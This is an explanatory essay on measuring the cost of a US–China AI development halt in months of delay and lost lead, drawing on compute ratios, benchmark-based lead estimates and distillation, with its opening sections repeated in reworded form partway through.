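# The cost of an AI pause in months: lead time, cancelled compute spending and cheating

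## What does it mean to price an AI halt in months?

An AI halt is an agreed or imposed stop to work that makes the most capable AI systems, known as frontier models, more capable. People can keep using existing models. Supporters, many of whom call it a "pause", want a halt because it delays dangerous capabilities and gives safety research more time. The usual objection is that rivals will not stop, so a government that holds back its own companies may lose its technological lead to a country that does not. In the current debate, the United States leads and China follows. President Trump put the objection bluntly when he said "whoever wins AI wins" (Reuters, quoted in Kumari's *AI slow down*, 2026).

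The benefit of an AI halt and the objection to it can both be measured in months: how many months the halt delays a dangerous capability, and how many months of its lead the leader gives up.

Two events in 2026 brought these questions into politics. In late July, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, Pacing the Frontier, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI development. The blogger thezvi, who reprints the letter in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, stresses that the signatories want the ability to slow down later and did not call for a slowdown now. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, went further in September. He argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI has begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and that companies must improve their models more slowly so that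 safety work can keep up. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI also said that development needs to slow, according to AP's *The problem with slowing down AI*.

Governments were less enthusiastic. Leicht and Singer (2026) report in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* that China's foreign ministry dismissed the calls as fearmongering. They think this position may change if Chinese companies start to see dangerous behaviour in their own models. At the end of September, the US government responded by signing a voluntary accord with six companies on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

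The letter and the lab heads' appeals called for pacing, which means slowing frontier development without stopping it. In November, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The think tank IFP objects that "pacing" is vague enough to cover many different policies. A full stop is well defined, which makes it the natural case to calculate. Other things equal, a slowdown would reduce the leader's lead by less than a stop of the same length.

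### Delay and lead are separate costs

AI progress has two main inputs. The first is compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity that companies use to train and run models. The second is algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that produce a more capable model from the same compute. Algorithmic progress also depends on compute, because researchers need it to test ideas. The economist Gan (2026) assumes in *Agreements Have a Clock* that the speed of research grows with the square root of the compute used for it, so four times the compute doubles the speed. The exponent, here one half, is called the research elasticity, and compute raised to that exponent is called research capacity.

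A halt on AI research does not by itself stop companies from adding chips to their data centres. If they keep adding them while nobody may train a stronger model, unused research capacity builds up, and progress after the halt is faster than it was before. This unused capacity is called the overhang, and because of it a two-year halt will usually delay a capability by less than two years. The net delay is how many months later a given capability arrives because of the halt, after subtracting the time made up by faster progress on restart and by any secret programme in the meantime.

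Lead loss is the number of months of lead that the leader gives up, compared with no halt. A halt can do well on one measure and badly on the other. In an invented example, the leader is 24 months away from some dangerous capability and the follower, six months behind, is 30 months away. Under one treaty, both countries accept the leader's present level as a ceiling for two years and buy very few new chips. The follower catches up in that time, and after the restart each needs 22 months to finish. Under a different treaty, both countries freeze exactly where they stand for one year but keep buying chips, with the leader buying more. After the restart, the leader finishes its 24 months of work in 15 months, and the follower finishes its 30 months of work in 21.

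| Invented case | Leader arrives | Follower arrives | Net delay | Lead loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No halt | month 24 | month 30 | – | – |
| Two-year ceiling, few new chips | month 46 | month 46 | 22 months | 6 months |
| One-year freeze, chip buying continues | month 27 | month 33 | 3 months | 0 months |

A government that worries mainly about its rival would pick the one-year freeze, but one that worries mainly about the capability would have little use for it. A year of inspections and idle laboratories would delay the capability by only three months.

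### Lead, capability gap and catch-up time

The word "lead" can refer to several quantities. One is the number of months since the leader had the capability that the follower has now. On a chart of capability against time, this is the horizontal distance from the follower's current position back to the leader's curve.

The vertical distance from the same position up to the leader's present level is the capability gap, which is measured in units of capability rather than months. Gan measures it on an index where 0 is the Automated Coder, an AI that fully automates coding, and 1 is TED-AI (top-expert-dominating AI), which outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

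Suppose the leader stops. Its curve goes flat, and the follower's curve keeps rising until it meets the flat line. The catch-up time is how long that takes.

A lead is how long ago the leader was where the follower is now, while catch-up time is how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current level. The two are equal only if the follower covers the same ground at the leader's old speed, and there is good reason to doubt that it would. Part of the follower's progress comes from diffusion, which means gaining from the leader's work through published ideas, hiring, theft, or distillation (training one model on the outputs of a stronger one). Once the leader stops, the follower has less and less left to copy as it catches up, so it slows down.

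The size of the correction is uncertain. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, puts the American lead at roughly 4 to 8 months but the catch-up time at about a year. Gan's model also has a six-month lead and a 12-month catch-up time, but it isn't independent support because Gan took those targets from the same group. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives a shorter estimate, suggesting that the nearest Chinese company might catch up around six months into an American pause. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that wants superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, delayed until someone can build it safely. Its estimate is about what you would get by assuming that the catch-up time equals the lead.

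Growing compute has the opposite effect. If a treaty halts both countries for two years in Gan's model, the capability gap stays the same. But the safety margin, meaning the time the follower would need to close that gap, falls from 12 months to under six because the follower has far more chips by then.

A lead measured by the calendar also grows during a joint halt, even though neither country advances. If the lead is the time since the leader reached the follower's present level, a one-year halt adds twelve months to it. Any account of a joint halt therefore has to leave out the months of the halt itself.

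### Three designs for a halt

How much lead a halt costs depends heavily on who has to stop, and at what level.

If the leader stops alone, the follower can still advance through its own research and whatever it can copy. Once it catches up, further waiting by the old leader no longer delays the frontier and only puts the old leader behind. The AI Futures Project still thinks a stop or slowdown by the United States alone is worthwhile, partly because it would also slow China, whose companies would have weaker American models to distil and less advanced algorithms to steal. But it estimates that the resulting delay would be at most a year or so, compared with years and potentially decades under an international agreement.

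Both countries may instead stop where they stand, which is the central case in Gan's paper. Each side gives up capability research and the adoption of anything that would make its models more capable, but continues safety research. The gap stays fixed as long as both comply, so unlike a lone stop, the halt has no built-in expiry date. Its weak point is the covert programme, meaning secret frontier development that breaks the halt. The response window is the time each country has to detect a secret advance and restart its own work before the cheat overtakes it.

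A common ceiling limits how capable anyone's models may become. If it is set at the leader's present level, the leader must stop at once, while the follower can keep improving its models until they reach that level. If the ceiling stays in place longer than the follower needs to catch up, the leader loses its whole lead even if nobody cheats. The chance to catch up gives the follower a reason to sign, though the terms look poor for the leader. Under a freeze in place, China would have to accept being second for as long as the freeze lasted.

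For a halt that binds both countries, the change in the lead comes down to one sum:

*lead after the halt = lead before the halt − ground the follower gains by cheating − ground it gains through diffusion that continues ± the effect of changed hardware plans*

Each term is in months of progress. The cheating term can change sign, because the leader might run a covert programme as well.

Diffusion can continue after the leader stops, even if the leader produces nothing new. The follower is still months behind, so it can learn from the leader's existing models and published papers, or steal its unpublished methods. Gan's freeze removes the diffusion term by assuming that both sides agree to adopt nothing that would raise capability. An inspector would have a hard time enforcing that agreement, and I think it would be harder than counting chips.

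## What does it mean to price an AI halt in months?

An AI halt is an agreed or imposed stop to work on making frontier models, the most capable AI systems, more capable. People can go on using existing models. Supporters, many of whom call it a "pause", want to delay dangerous capabilities and give safety research more time. The usual objection is that rivals will not stop, so a government that holds back its own companies may lose its technological lead to a country that does not. In the current debate, the leader is the United States and the follower is China. President Trump put the objection bluntly when he said "whoever wins AI wins" (Reuters, quoted in Kumari, 2026, *AI slow down*).

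The benefit of a halt and the objection to it can both be measured in months. The benefit is the number of months by which the halt delays a dangerous capability, and the objection concerns how many months of its lead the leader gives up.

Two events in 2026 brought these questions into politics. In late July, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, Pacing the Frontier, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. The blogger thezvi reprints the full text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* and stresses that the signatories want the ability to slow down later and did not call for a slowdown now. In September, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, went further. He argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI has begun to speed up the building of its own successors and that companies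 must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI also said that development needs to slow, according to AP's *The problem with slowing down AI*.

Governments were less receptive to the calls. *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) reports that China's foreign ministry dismissed them as fearmongering, though Singer thinks that position may change if Chinese companies start to see evidence of catastrophic risk in their own models. Washington responded at the end of September with a voluntary accord with six companies on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

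Neither the letter nor the lab heads' appeals called for a halt. Pacing means slowing frontier development without stopping it, and in November Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The think tank IFP objects that "pacing" is vague enough to cover many different policies. A full stop is well defined, so it is the natural case to calculate. Other things equal, a slowdown would reduce the leader's lead by less than a stop of the same length.

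### Delay and lead are separate costs

AI progress depends mainly on compute and algorithmic progress. Compute is the chips, data centres and electricity that companies use to train and run models. Algorithmic progress means better methods that produce a more capable model from the same compute. It also depends on compute, because researchers need compute to test their ideas. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Gan (2026) assumes that the speed of research grows with the square root of compute, so four times the compute doubles the pace. The exponent, here one half, is called the research elasticity, and compute raised to that exponent is called research capacity.

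A halt on training stronger AI models does not by itself stop companies from filling data centres with chips. If they continue, unused research capacity builds up, and progress after the halt is faster than it was before. This unused capacity is called the overhang, and because of it a two-year halt will usually delay a capability by less than two years. The net delay for a given capability is the length of the halt in months, minus the time made up by faster progress after the restart and by any secret programme during the halt.

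Lead loss is the number of months of lead that the leader gives up, compared with no halt. A halt can do well on delay and badly on lead loss, or the reverse. In an invented example, the leader is 24 months away from some dangerous capability and the follower is six months behind, at 30. Under one treaty, both countries accept the leader's present level as a ceiling for two years and buy very few new chips. The follower catches up during the halt, and each country then needs 22 months to finish, so the leader arrives 22 months later than it would have and has lost its whole lead. Under a different treaty, both countries freeze at their current levels for one year but keep buying chips, the leader more than the follower. After the restart, the leader does its 24 months of work in 15 and the follower does its 30 in 21, so the leader keeps its six-month lead but arrives only three months later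 than it would have.

| Invented case | Leader arrives | Follower arrives | Net delay | Lead loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No halt | month 24 | month 30 | – | – |
| Two-year ceiling, few new chips | month 46 | month 46 | 22 months | 6 months |
| One-year freeze, chip buying continues | month 27 | month 33 | 3 months | 0 months |

A government that worries mainly about its rival would pick the one-year freeze. The freeze would be of little use to one that worries mainly about the capability, since a year of inspections and idle laboratories would delay the capability by only three months.

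### Lead, capability gap and catch-up time

People use the word "lead" for several different quantities. Here it means how many months ago the leader had the capability the follower has now. On a chart of capability over time, this is the horizontal distance from the follower's present position back to the leader's curve.

The vertical distance from the same position up to the leader's present level is the capability gap, which is measured in capability rather than months. Gan uses an index that runs from 0 at the Automated Coder, an AI that fully automates coding, to 1 at TED-AI (top-expert-dominating AI), which outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

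If the leader stops, its curve goes flat while the follower's curve continues. The catch-up time is how long the follower's curve takes to meet the flat line.

The leader's lead is how long ago it was at the follower's current level, and catch-up time is how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current level. The two are equal only if the follower covers that ground as fast as the leader did. There is good reason to doubt that it would, because part of the follower's progress comes from diffusion, the spread of the leader's work through published ideas, hiring, theft, or distillation (training one model on the outputs of a stronger one). Once the leader stops advancing, there is less and less left to copy, so the follower slows down as it catches up.

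The size of the correction is uncertain. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, puts the American lead at roughly 4 to 8 months but the catch-up time at about a year. Gan's model also has a six-month lead and a 12-month catch-up time, but Gan took those targets from the same group, so the match is not independent support. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) delayed until someone can build it safely, gave a shorter figure. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) thought that the nearest Chinese company might take around six months to catch up if the US paused. That is about the figure you get by assuming that catch-up time equals the lead.

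Growing compute has the opposite effect. If a treaty halts AI development in both countries for two years, the capability gap in Gan's model stays the same. But the leader's safety margin, the time the follower would need to close that gap, falls from 12 months to under six, because the follower has far more chips by then.

Measuring the lead in calendar time is also misleading during a joint halt. The lead is then the time since the leader reached the follower's present level, so if both countries stop for a year, it grows by twelve months even though neither has advanced. An account of a joint halt must therefore exclude the months when both were stopped.

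### Three designs and one sum

How much lead a halt costs depends heavily on who has to stop, and at what level.

If the leader stops alone, the follower keeps all of its own research and whatever it can still copy, so the pause delays the frontier only until the follower catches up. After that, further waiting only puts the old leader behind. The AI Futures Project still thinks restraint by the United States alone is worthwhile, partly because it would also slow China, whose companies would have weaker American models to distil and less advanced algorithms to steal. But it estimates that acting alone would delay AI by at most a year or so, compared with years and potentially decades under an international agreement.

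In the central case of Gan's paper, both countries instead stop where they are. Each side gives up capability research and the adoption of anything that would make its models more capable, while safety research continues. The gap stays fixed as long as both comply, so catch-up time no longer limits the length of the halt. The main weakness is that either country could run a covert programme, meaning secret frontier development that breaks the halt. Each country needs to detect a secret advance and restart its own work before the cheating country overtakes it, and the time available to do this is the response window.

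A common ceiling limits how capable anyone's models may become. If it is set at the leader's present level, the leader must stop at once, while the follower can keep advancing until it reaches that level. If the ceiling stays in place longer than the follower needs to catch up, the leader loses its whole lead even if nobody cheats. The chance to catch up gives China, the follower, a reason to sign, though this looks like a poor deal for the leader. A freeze in place would instead keep China second for as long as it lasted.

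For a halt that binds both countries, the change in the lead comes down to one sum:

*lead after the halt = lead before the halt − ground the follower gains by cheating − ground it gains through diffusion that continues ± the effect of changed hardware plans*

Each term is in months of progress. The cheating term can change sign, because the leader might run a covert programme as well.

Diffusion can continue during a halt, even though the leader has nothing new to leak. The follower is still months behind, so it can learn from the leader's existing models, which stay on the market, from its published papers, and from any unpublished methods it steals. Gan's freeze removes this term by assuming that both sides agree to adopt nothing that would raise capability. Inspectors would probably find that promise harder to check than the number of chips.

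Hardware plans can lengthen or shorten the lead. If both countries cancel chip orders because of the halt, the one that had planned to buy more, presumably the leader, loses more. If both keep buying, the bigger buyer ends the halt with the larger overhang and pulls away. If the rules let the follower keep working, as they do under a ceiling or when the leader stops alone, its progress also reduces the lead, and this is quite possibly the largest deduction.

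### The two fullest proposals

*AI 2040: Plan A* is a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in July 2026 as a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an unofficial account by a contributor to the scenario, they jointly control the supply of new chips, share knowledge of where existing chips are, and move nearly all of those to data centres that both sides audit. From the early 2030s, companies train stronger models under a capability ceiling that the two countries raise together, and people everywhere get access to the results. By Gan's dates, the halt itself begins in 2035, with AI at about the level of top human experts, and development restarts in 2040. The AI Futures Project says superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 without government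 action, so the scenario has a net delay of ten years. Only five of those years come from the halt, and the rest come from the slow, supervised development before it. Because the ceiling applies to both countries, the United States gives up its lead. Astral Codex Ten counts this among China's reasons to agree, since China is behind and would benefit from an enforced tie.

The MIRI draft is stricter and could last for decades. Scher and colleagues propose a coalition, led by the United States and China, that bans any new training run above 10^24 FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones need neither. Nobody may keep more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. An H100-equivalent (H100e) is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip, and 16 of those chips cost about $500,000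 in 2025. Because better algorithms could make even small training runs dangerous, the draft also restricts research that leads toward superintelligence or would undermine verification. The ban starts below the scale of models that companies had already trained by 2025, such as the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 at roughly 4 × 10^24 FLOP, so the follower could not catch up with the leader by training larger models, whereas under Plan A it could. Scher and colleagues still list the loss of the American lead among the drawbacks of their agreement, but they accept it because they think a race to superintelligence would be worse.

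## How far ahead is the leader now?

The calculation for a joint halt starts from the United States' lead on the day both countries stop. Researchers estimate this lead in two ways. One is to test both countries' models and find how long ago American models scored as well as the best Chinese models do now. In 2026 this has mostly given four to eight months. The other is to compare how much compute each country has and estimate how far behind China should be, which gives about 13 months.

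### Test scores

The most quoted figure comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models and the hardware behind them. From 2023 to about the end of 2025, Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

Comparing models across several years is hard because they rarely take the same tests. A benchmark, meaning a standard set of test tasks, stops being useful once every new model gets nearly everything right, and old models score close to zero on the benchmarks that replace it. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets around this by putting models and benchmarks on one scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out the statistics behind it. Every model has a capability, and every benchmark has a difficulty and a slope:

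*expected score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))*

Here σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and a steeper slope means scores rise faster with capability. A computer looks for the values that best fit all the known scores at once. This allows comparisons between two models with no benchmark in common, as long as other models link their tests.

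Epoch AI converts the index into months by taking the best Chinese model on each day and finding the last date on which the leading American model was no better. It treats scores within one point as equal. For example, OpenAI released its o3 model on April 16, 2025, and by mid-December no Chinese model had passed it. The gap was eight months on December 16, and it grew by a day each day until a Chinese company released a better model.

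The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), estimated a lead of about eight months when it tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April. It used nine benchmarks in five fields (cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics) and weighted the fields equally. Its statistical method is similar to the ECI's but simpler. The chance that a model solves a task depends only on the model's capability minus the task's difficulty, with no slope term. On this scale, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 460 points above DeepSeek V4, so its odds of solving a given task were about 12 times as high.

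CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw any results, and it kept one of them, a software test called PortBench, private. V4 was about level with two-month-old American models on the benchmarks that DeepSeek picked for its own report, but on CAISI's it was about level with GPT-5, which was eight months old.

The AI Futures Project's range of 4 to 8 months includes both averages. In 2025 the project put China 3 to 6 months behind through 2028, but that estimate was part of a scenario and came mostly from reasoning about chips.

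Newer results mostly fall in the same range. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*, from December 2026, puts the gap at six and a half months across dozens of tests. In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cited an Epoch report that puts the Chinese model GLM 5.3 six to seven months behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Opus 5.5 was no longer the best American model by then, so the full gap was probably somewhat larger.

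According to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026), Stanford's AI Index suggests that Chinese models have largely erased the American lead, while David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, puts it at six to nine months. The Stanford result rests at least partly on Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. In March 2026 the best American model had 1,503 points there and the best Chinese model 1,464, a difference of 2.7% according to *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026). On this kind of rating scale, a 39-point lead means that the American model would win about 56% of the votes, so most users would hardly notice the difference. The ratings don't measure how many months of work separate the two models, and many Arena questions are probably too easy to show that gap.

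### Why the measured lead is uncertain

Companies release models every few weeks or months, so the measured lead moves in jumps. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) notes that OpenAI's GPT-4 stayed at the top of the ECI for about a year after March 2023. No model since has stayed there for much more than three months. The first Chinese model to pass GPT-4 appeared in May 2024. This gap is the 14-month maximum, and it raises the seven-month average.

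The gap looks smallest when a strong Chinese model has just been released, which is also when most people write about it. The Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026. The blogger scaling01 estimated from early results that its ECI score lay between those of two American models, which put it 4.4 to 5.3 months behind (*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, 2026). Smooth trend lines through each country's best models gave 6.1 months. Trend lines are less sensitive to release dates, but they would also be slow to show a real change of pace.

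The choice of index mattered even more. On the index of the testing company Artificial Analysis, scaling01 found Kimi K3 only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind. Tasks for AI agents and short coding problems make up 58% of that index, and Kimi K3 is good at both. The gap had changed again by the end of November. Tom's Hardware reports a score of 65 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 47 for the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. This is due partly to new American models and partly to a change in how Artificial Analysis calculates the score.

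All of these figures are based on public release dates. American companies often use their best models internally for months before release, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly, so these dates understate the lead. ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, adds two months to correct for this, based on its writer's personal estimate. In at least one well-documented case, Anthropic's staff had access to Claude Mythos Preview from February 24, 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. With the correction, the average lead would be about nine months. This is arguably the better number for a halt, since an order to stop would leave each company with its best internal model.

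The lead also differs between skills. ChinaTalk thinks China is closest in agentic coding, where a model writes, runs and corrects software on its own. Kimi K3, for example, topped Arena's coding leaderboard within hours of its launch, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*, and scaling01 judged its coding comparable to that of the best public American models. It did worse in hard mathematics, scoring below the seven-month-old GPT-5.2 Pro on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult problems.

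Even in coding, the gap depends on whether developers could have prepared for the test. On SWE-Bench Verified, a well-known public benchmark, DeepSeek V4 scored 74% and GPT-5.5 scored 81%. On PortBench, which involves rewriting a program in a different programming language, CAISI measured 44% for DeepSeek V4 and 78% for GPT-5.5. Chinese and American models also do about equally well on competition mathematics, but nearly all the scores are above 90%, which leaves little room for a gap to show.

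When the frontier moves quickly, as it has in cybersecurity, a follower can be a few months behind and still much less capable. The UK's AI Security Institute found that leading Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download, matched American models from four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months, as NDTV reports. Dagens PS's *Kinas AI-utvecklare knappar in* makes clear that this was a test of hacking skills, such as finding security flaws and carrying out long attacks. On CAISI's hacking benchmark, DeepSeek V4 solved only 32% of the tasks, while GPT-5.5 solved 71%. American models were improving so fast that Claude Opus 4.6, only about two months old at the time, solved 46%.

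Coding is probably the ability that matters most for a halt, because AI research is largely software work and a model that codes well can help build the next one. A government concerned mainly with coding ability should use an estimate of the lead from the lower end of the range.

### From compute to months

The other estimate ignores test scores on the follower's side. Suppose the leader has R times as much compute as the follower and both use equally good algorithms. Effective compute means physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that run on it. If the leader's effective compute grows at a steady rate of g per month, it was smaller by a factor of e^(g × t) t months ago. The leader was where the follower is now when that factor equalled R, so

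*months = ln(R) / g*

The Institute for Progress (IFP) estimates that the top American labs have about 16 times as much AI compute as the Chinese labs, and that this alone should give them a lead of about 13 months. According to ChinaTalk, IFP converted compute into months using how capabilities have scaled with compute in the past, and Heffernan adds that it used the ECI. In the formula, g is the natural logarithm of 16 (2.77) divided by 13, or about 0.21, which means that effective compute doubles every three and a quarter months and grows about 13-fold in a year.

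This rate is fast but believable. Heffernan's *The 2030 Compute Landscape* cites Epoch's finding that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Better algorithms would then have to supply the remaining factor of about 2.6 a year.

The table applies the formula to several ratios. The last column uses the growth of training compute alone (g = 0.13) and shows how long ago the leader had as much compute as the follower has now.

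| Leader's compute divided by follower's | Expected lead in capability (g = 0.21) | Lag in compute alone (g = 0.13) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.5 months | 12 months |
| 10 | 10.8 months | 17 months |
| 16 | 13 months | 21 months |

The leader's lead in capability is shorter than the follower's lag in compute because the follower trains with today's algorithms, which are better than those the leader had when it last had as few chips. If the follower's algorithms are worse than the leader's current ones, the expected lead is longer than the table shows.

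Errors in the ratio have a limited effect because the formula uses its logarithm. Doubling the ratio always adds three and a quarter months, whether it goes from 5 to 10 or from 16 to 32. An error in g matters more, since halving g doubles the answer. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, for instance, converts a tenfold compute advantage into one to two years, which implies a g between 0.10 and 0.19.

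The growth rate has probably not been constant either. Epoch AI found that the best score on the ECI began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the time that companies turned to reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. If effective compute has been growing 90% faster since then, and the 0.21 reflects the slower years, a 16-fold advantage would be worth only about seven months. But the faster rise may instead mean that each doubling of effective compute now adds more capability. In that case, both countries' capabilities improve faster for the same growth in compute, and the formula still gives 13 months.

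### What the compute ratios count

Published ratios range from about 5 to more than 50, mainly because they count different things.

The lowest ratios compare whole countries. The AI Futures Project estimated that in 2024 the United States had about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips and China about 15%, a ratio of 5. Astral Codex Ten put the national ratio at 10 in November 2025. But no company has all of its country's chips, and the ratio between two companies can be much larger. In the AI Futures Project's figures, Google had about 15% of the world's advanced compute and DeepSeek barely 1%, a ratio of about 15.

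A government can change this by pooling its country's chips. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, China gathers 10% of the world's compute into a single national project, while the leading American company has 15 to 20%. The ratio falls to between 1.5 and 2, and the formula gives a lead of only two or three months. A country's chip count is therefore a poor guide to how good its best model is unless you also know how it divides the chips.

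IFP's ratio of 16 compares labs, so it is the most suitable one for predicting the gap between the best models. People inside the Chinese industry give similar or larger numbers. eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* reports that Lin Junyang, technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said American labs have 10 to 100 times as much compute. By the formula, that would mean a lead of 11 to 22 months.

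The ratio of 16 already includes the chips that Chinese labs rent in other countries. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that rented chips make up about a fifth of all Chinese compute, but a third of the compute in clusters large enough for frontier training. If Chinese labs lost that third and nothing replaced it, the ratio would rise from 16 to 24 and the expected lead from 13 months to 15. The six months in the title instead refer to how much later Chinese compute reaches a given level because of an American rule of November 2026 that restricts such rentals. ChinaTalk expects the gap in capability to be narrower than the gap in compute.

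Nobody knows China's total compute precisely. In April 2026, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated it at about 2.8 million H100e by two independent methods, but claimed accuracy only to within a factor of ten. IFP's figure in October was 4.6 million, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. Smuggling is one reason for the uncertainty. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e into China through 2025.

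The largest estimates of the American lead in computing power compare how much each country produces. The United States makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China, according to 80,000 Hours. But 80,000 Hours also expects American chips to supply about two-thirds of Chinese AI compute by the end of 2027, so the production ratio is a poor measure of what Chinese labs can use today. It is more useful for estimating what they would have left if all imports and rentals stopped.

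Another comparison is between single sites. In November 2026, Epoch estimated that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, had 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, a gap of about 14 times (Epoch AI's *Our latest work*). Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts the Chinese site at 81,000 H100e, with 141,000 expected in early 2028. According to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, the researchers measured the cooling equipment on satellite images, worked out how much heat it can remove and therefore how much power the chips can draw, and then used Huawei's sales to estimate which chips are inside.

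The formula would convert this ratio to a lead of about 12.5 months. That is close to IFP's figure but only weakly confirms it, because labs spread their work over many sites and Chinese labs do some of their most advanced training on rented chips abroad. The comparison is better evidence of what holds China back. Nvidia's newest chips do about 2.5 times as much computing per unit of electricity, so a Chinese site would have only 40% of the compute of an American site with the same power supply.

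A 16-fold advantage in compute should put the American labs about 13 months ahead, but the tests show a lead of only six and a half or seven. Unreleased American models explain only part of this gap, since ChinaTalk's correction for them raises the measured lead to about nine months. By the formula that gives 13 months, a lead of six and a half months corresponds to a fourfold compute advantage, so Chinese labs are building the models one would expect from labs with about four times their compute. IFP attributes the difference mainly to distillation.

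## How much of the follower's progress depends on the leader's models?

Chinese labs are about six months closer to American labs than you would expect from their compute alone. If that gain comes from using American models, Chinese labs will slow down when American labs stop, and the United States will lose less of its lead during a halt than it would against an independent rival. Chinese labs will keep most of their speed if the gain comes from their own research instead.

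Tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, split China's AI capability into a homegrown part, which comes from domestic compute, talent and data, and a part derived from the United States. They count smuggled chips in the American part. When analysing a halt, it makes more sense to count them as homegrown, because chips already in Chinese data centres would keep running if American labs stopped.

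### How the follower learns from the leader

Distillation is the best documented channel. The think tank CNAS (2026) points out that the developer can target a particular skill because it chooses what to ask the stronger model. Companies routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The dispute with China is about adversarial distillation, in which a company learns from a rival's model without permission.

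Distillation takes little compute because it skips the search for good answers. A frontier lab has no better model to imitate, so it relies on reinforcement learning, giving a model a goal and letting it experiment until something works. American labs now use more than half of their compute for this training, up from a twentieth in early 2024, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. A lab that distils the finished model gets the successful solutions without having to run the failed attempts.

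A follower also saves money by copying methods that others have already shown to work. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives the example of AlphaFold 2, a Google DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins. A small academic team that knew only the outline of its design built a somewhat less accurate program within seven months, using about half the compute. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several other labs had their own within months, and some needed several times less compute.

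Training material gets cheaper with age too. Frontier labs pay a premium for new datasets and for reinforcement-learning environments, which are practice tasks with an automatic check on whether the model succeeded. ChinaTalk notes that the same material often goes on wider sale months later at a much lower price. A lab that waits for it can therefore be months behind without being worse at research. AI Proem's *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs* argues that part of the Chinese lag is the wait for exclusivity on this material to end.

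Ideas also spread when researchers publish papers, gossip and change jobs. Finally, spies can steal unpublished methods or a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A follower that stole the weights of the leader's newest model would close the gap at once, and none of the estimates below accounts for that.

### What distillation is worth in months

IFP's estimate starts from the 13-month lead that a 16-fold compute advantage should give American labs. ChinaTalk reports that IFP estimates Chinese labs recover about 6.5 months, or half, of this lead through adversarial distillation. Because there is little direct evidence, IFP calibrates its estimate on published results such as DeepSeek's experiments with its R1 model. The estimate does not mean that half of China's progress comes from distillation.

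80,000 Hours compares the effect to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips. Under the formula for converting compute into months, halving the compute needed would recover only about three months, and cutting it to an eighth would recover nearly ten.

In the R1 experiments, DeepSeek trained small open models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family on about 800,000 examples that R1 had produced. Epoch AI calculates that these examples contained only about 4 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The table shows some of the results on two sets of maths problems, AIME and MATH, and on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions.

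| Model | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, the teacher | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled model, 32 billion parameters | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
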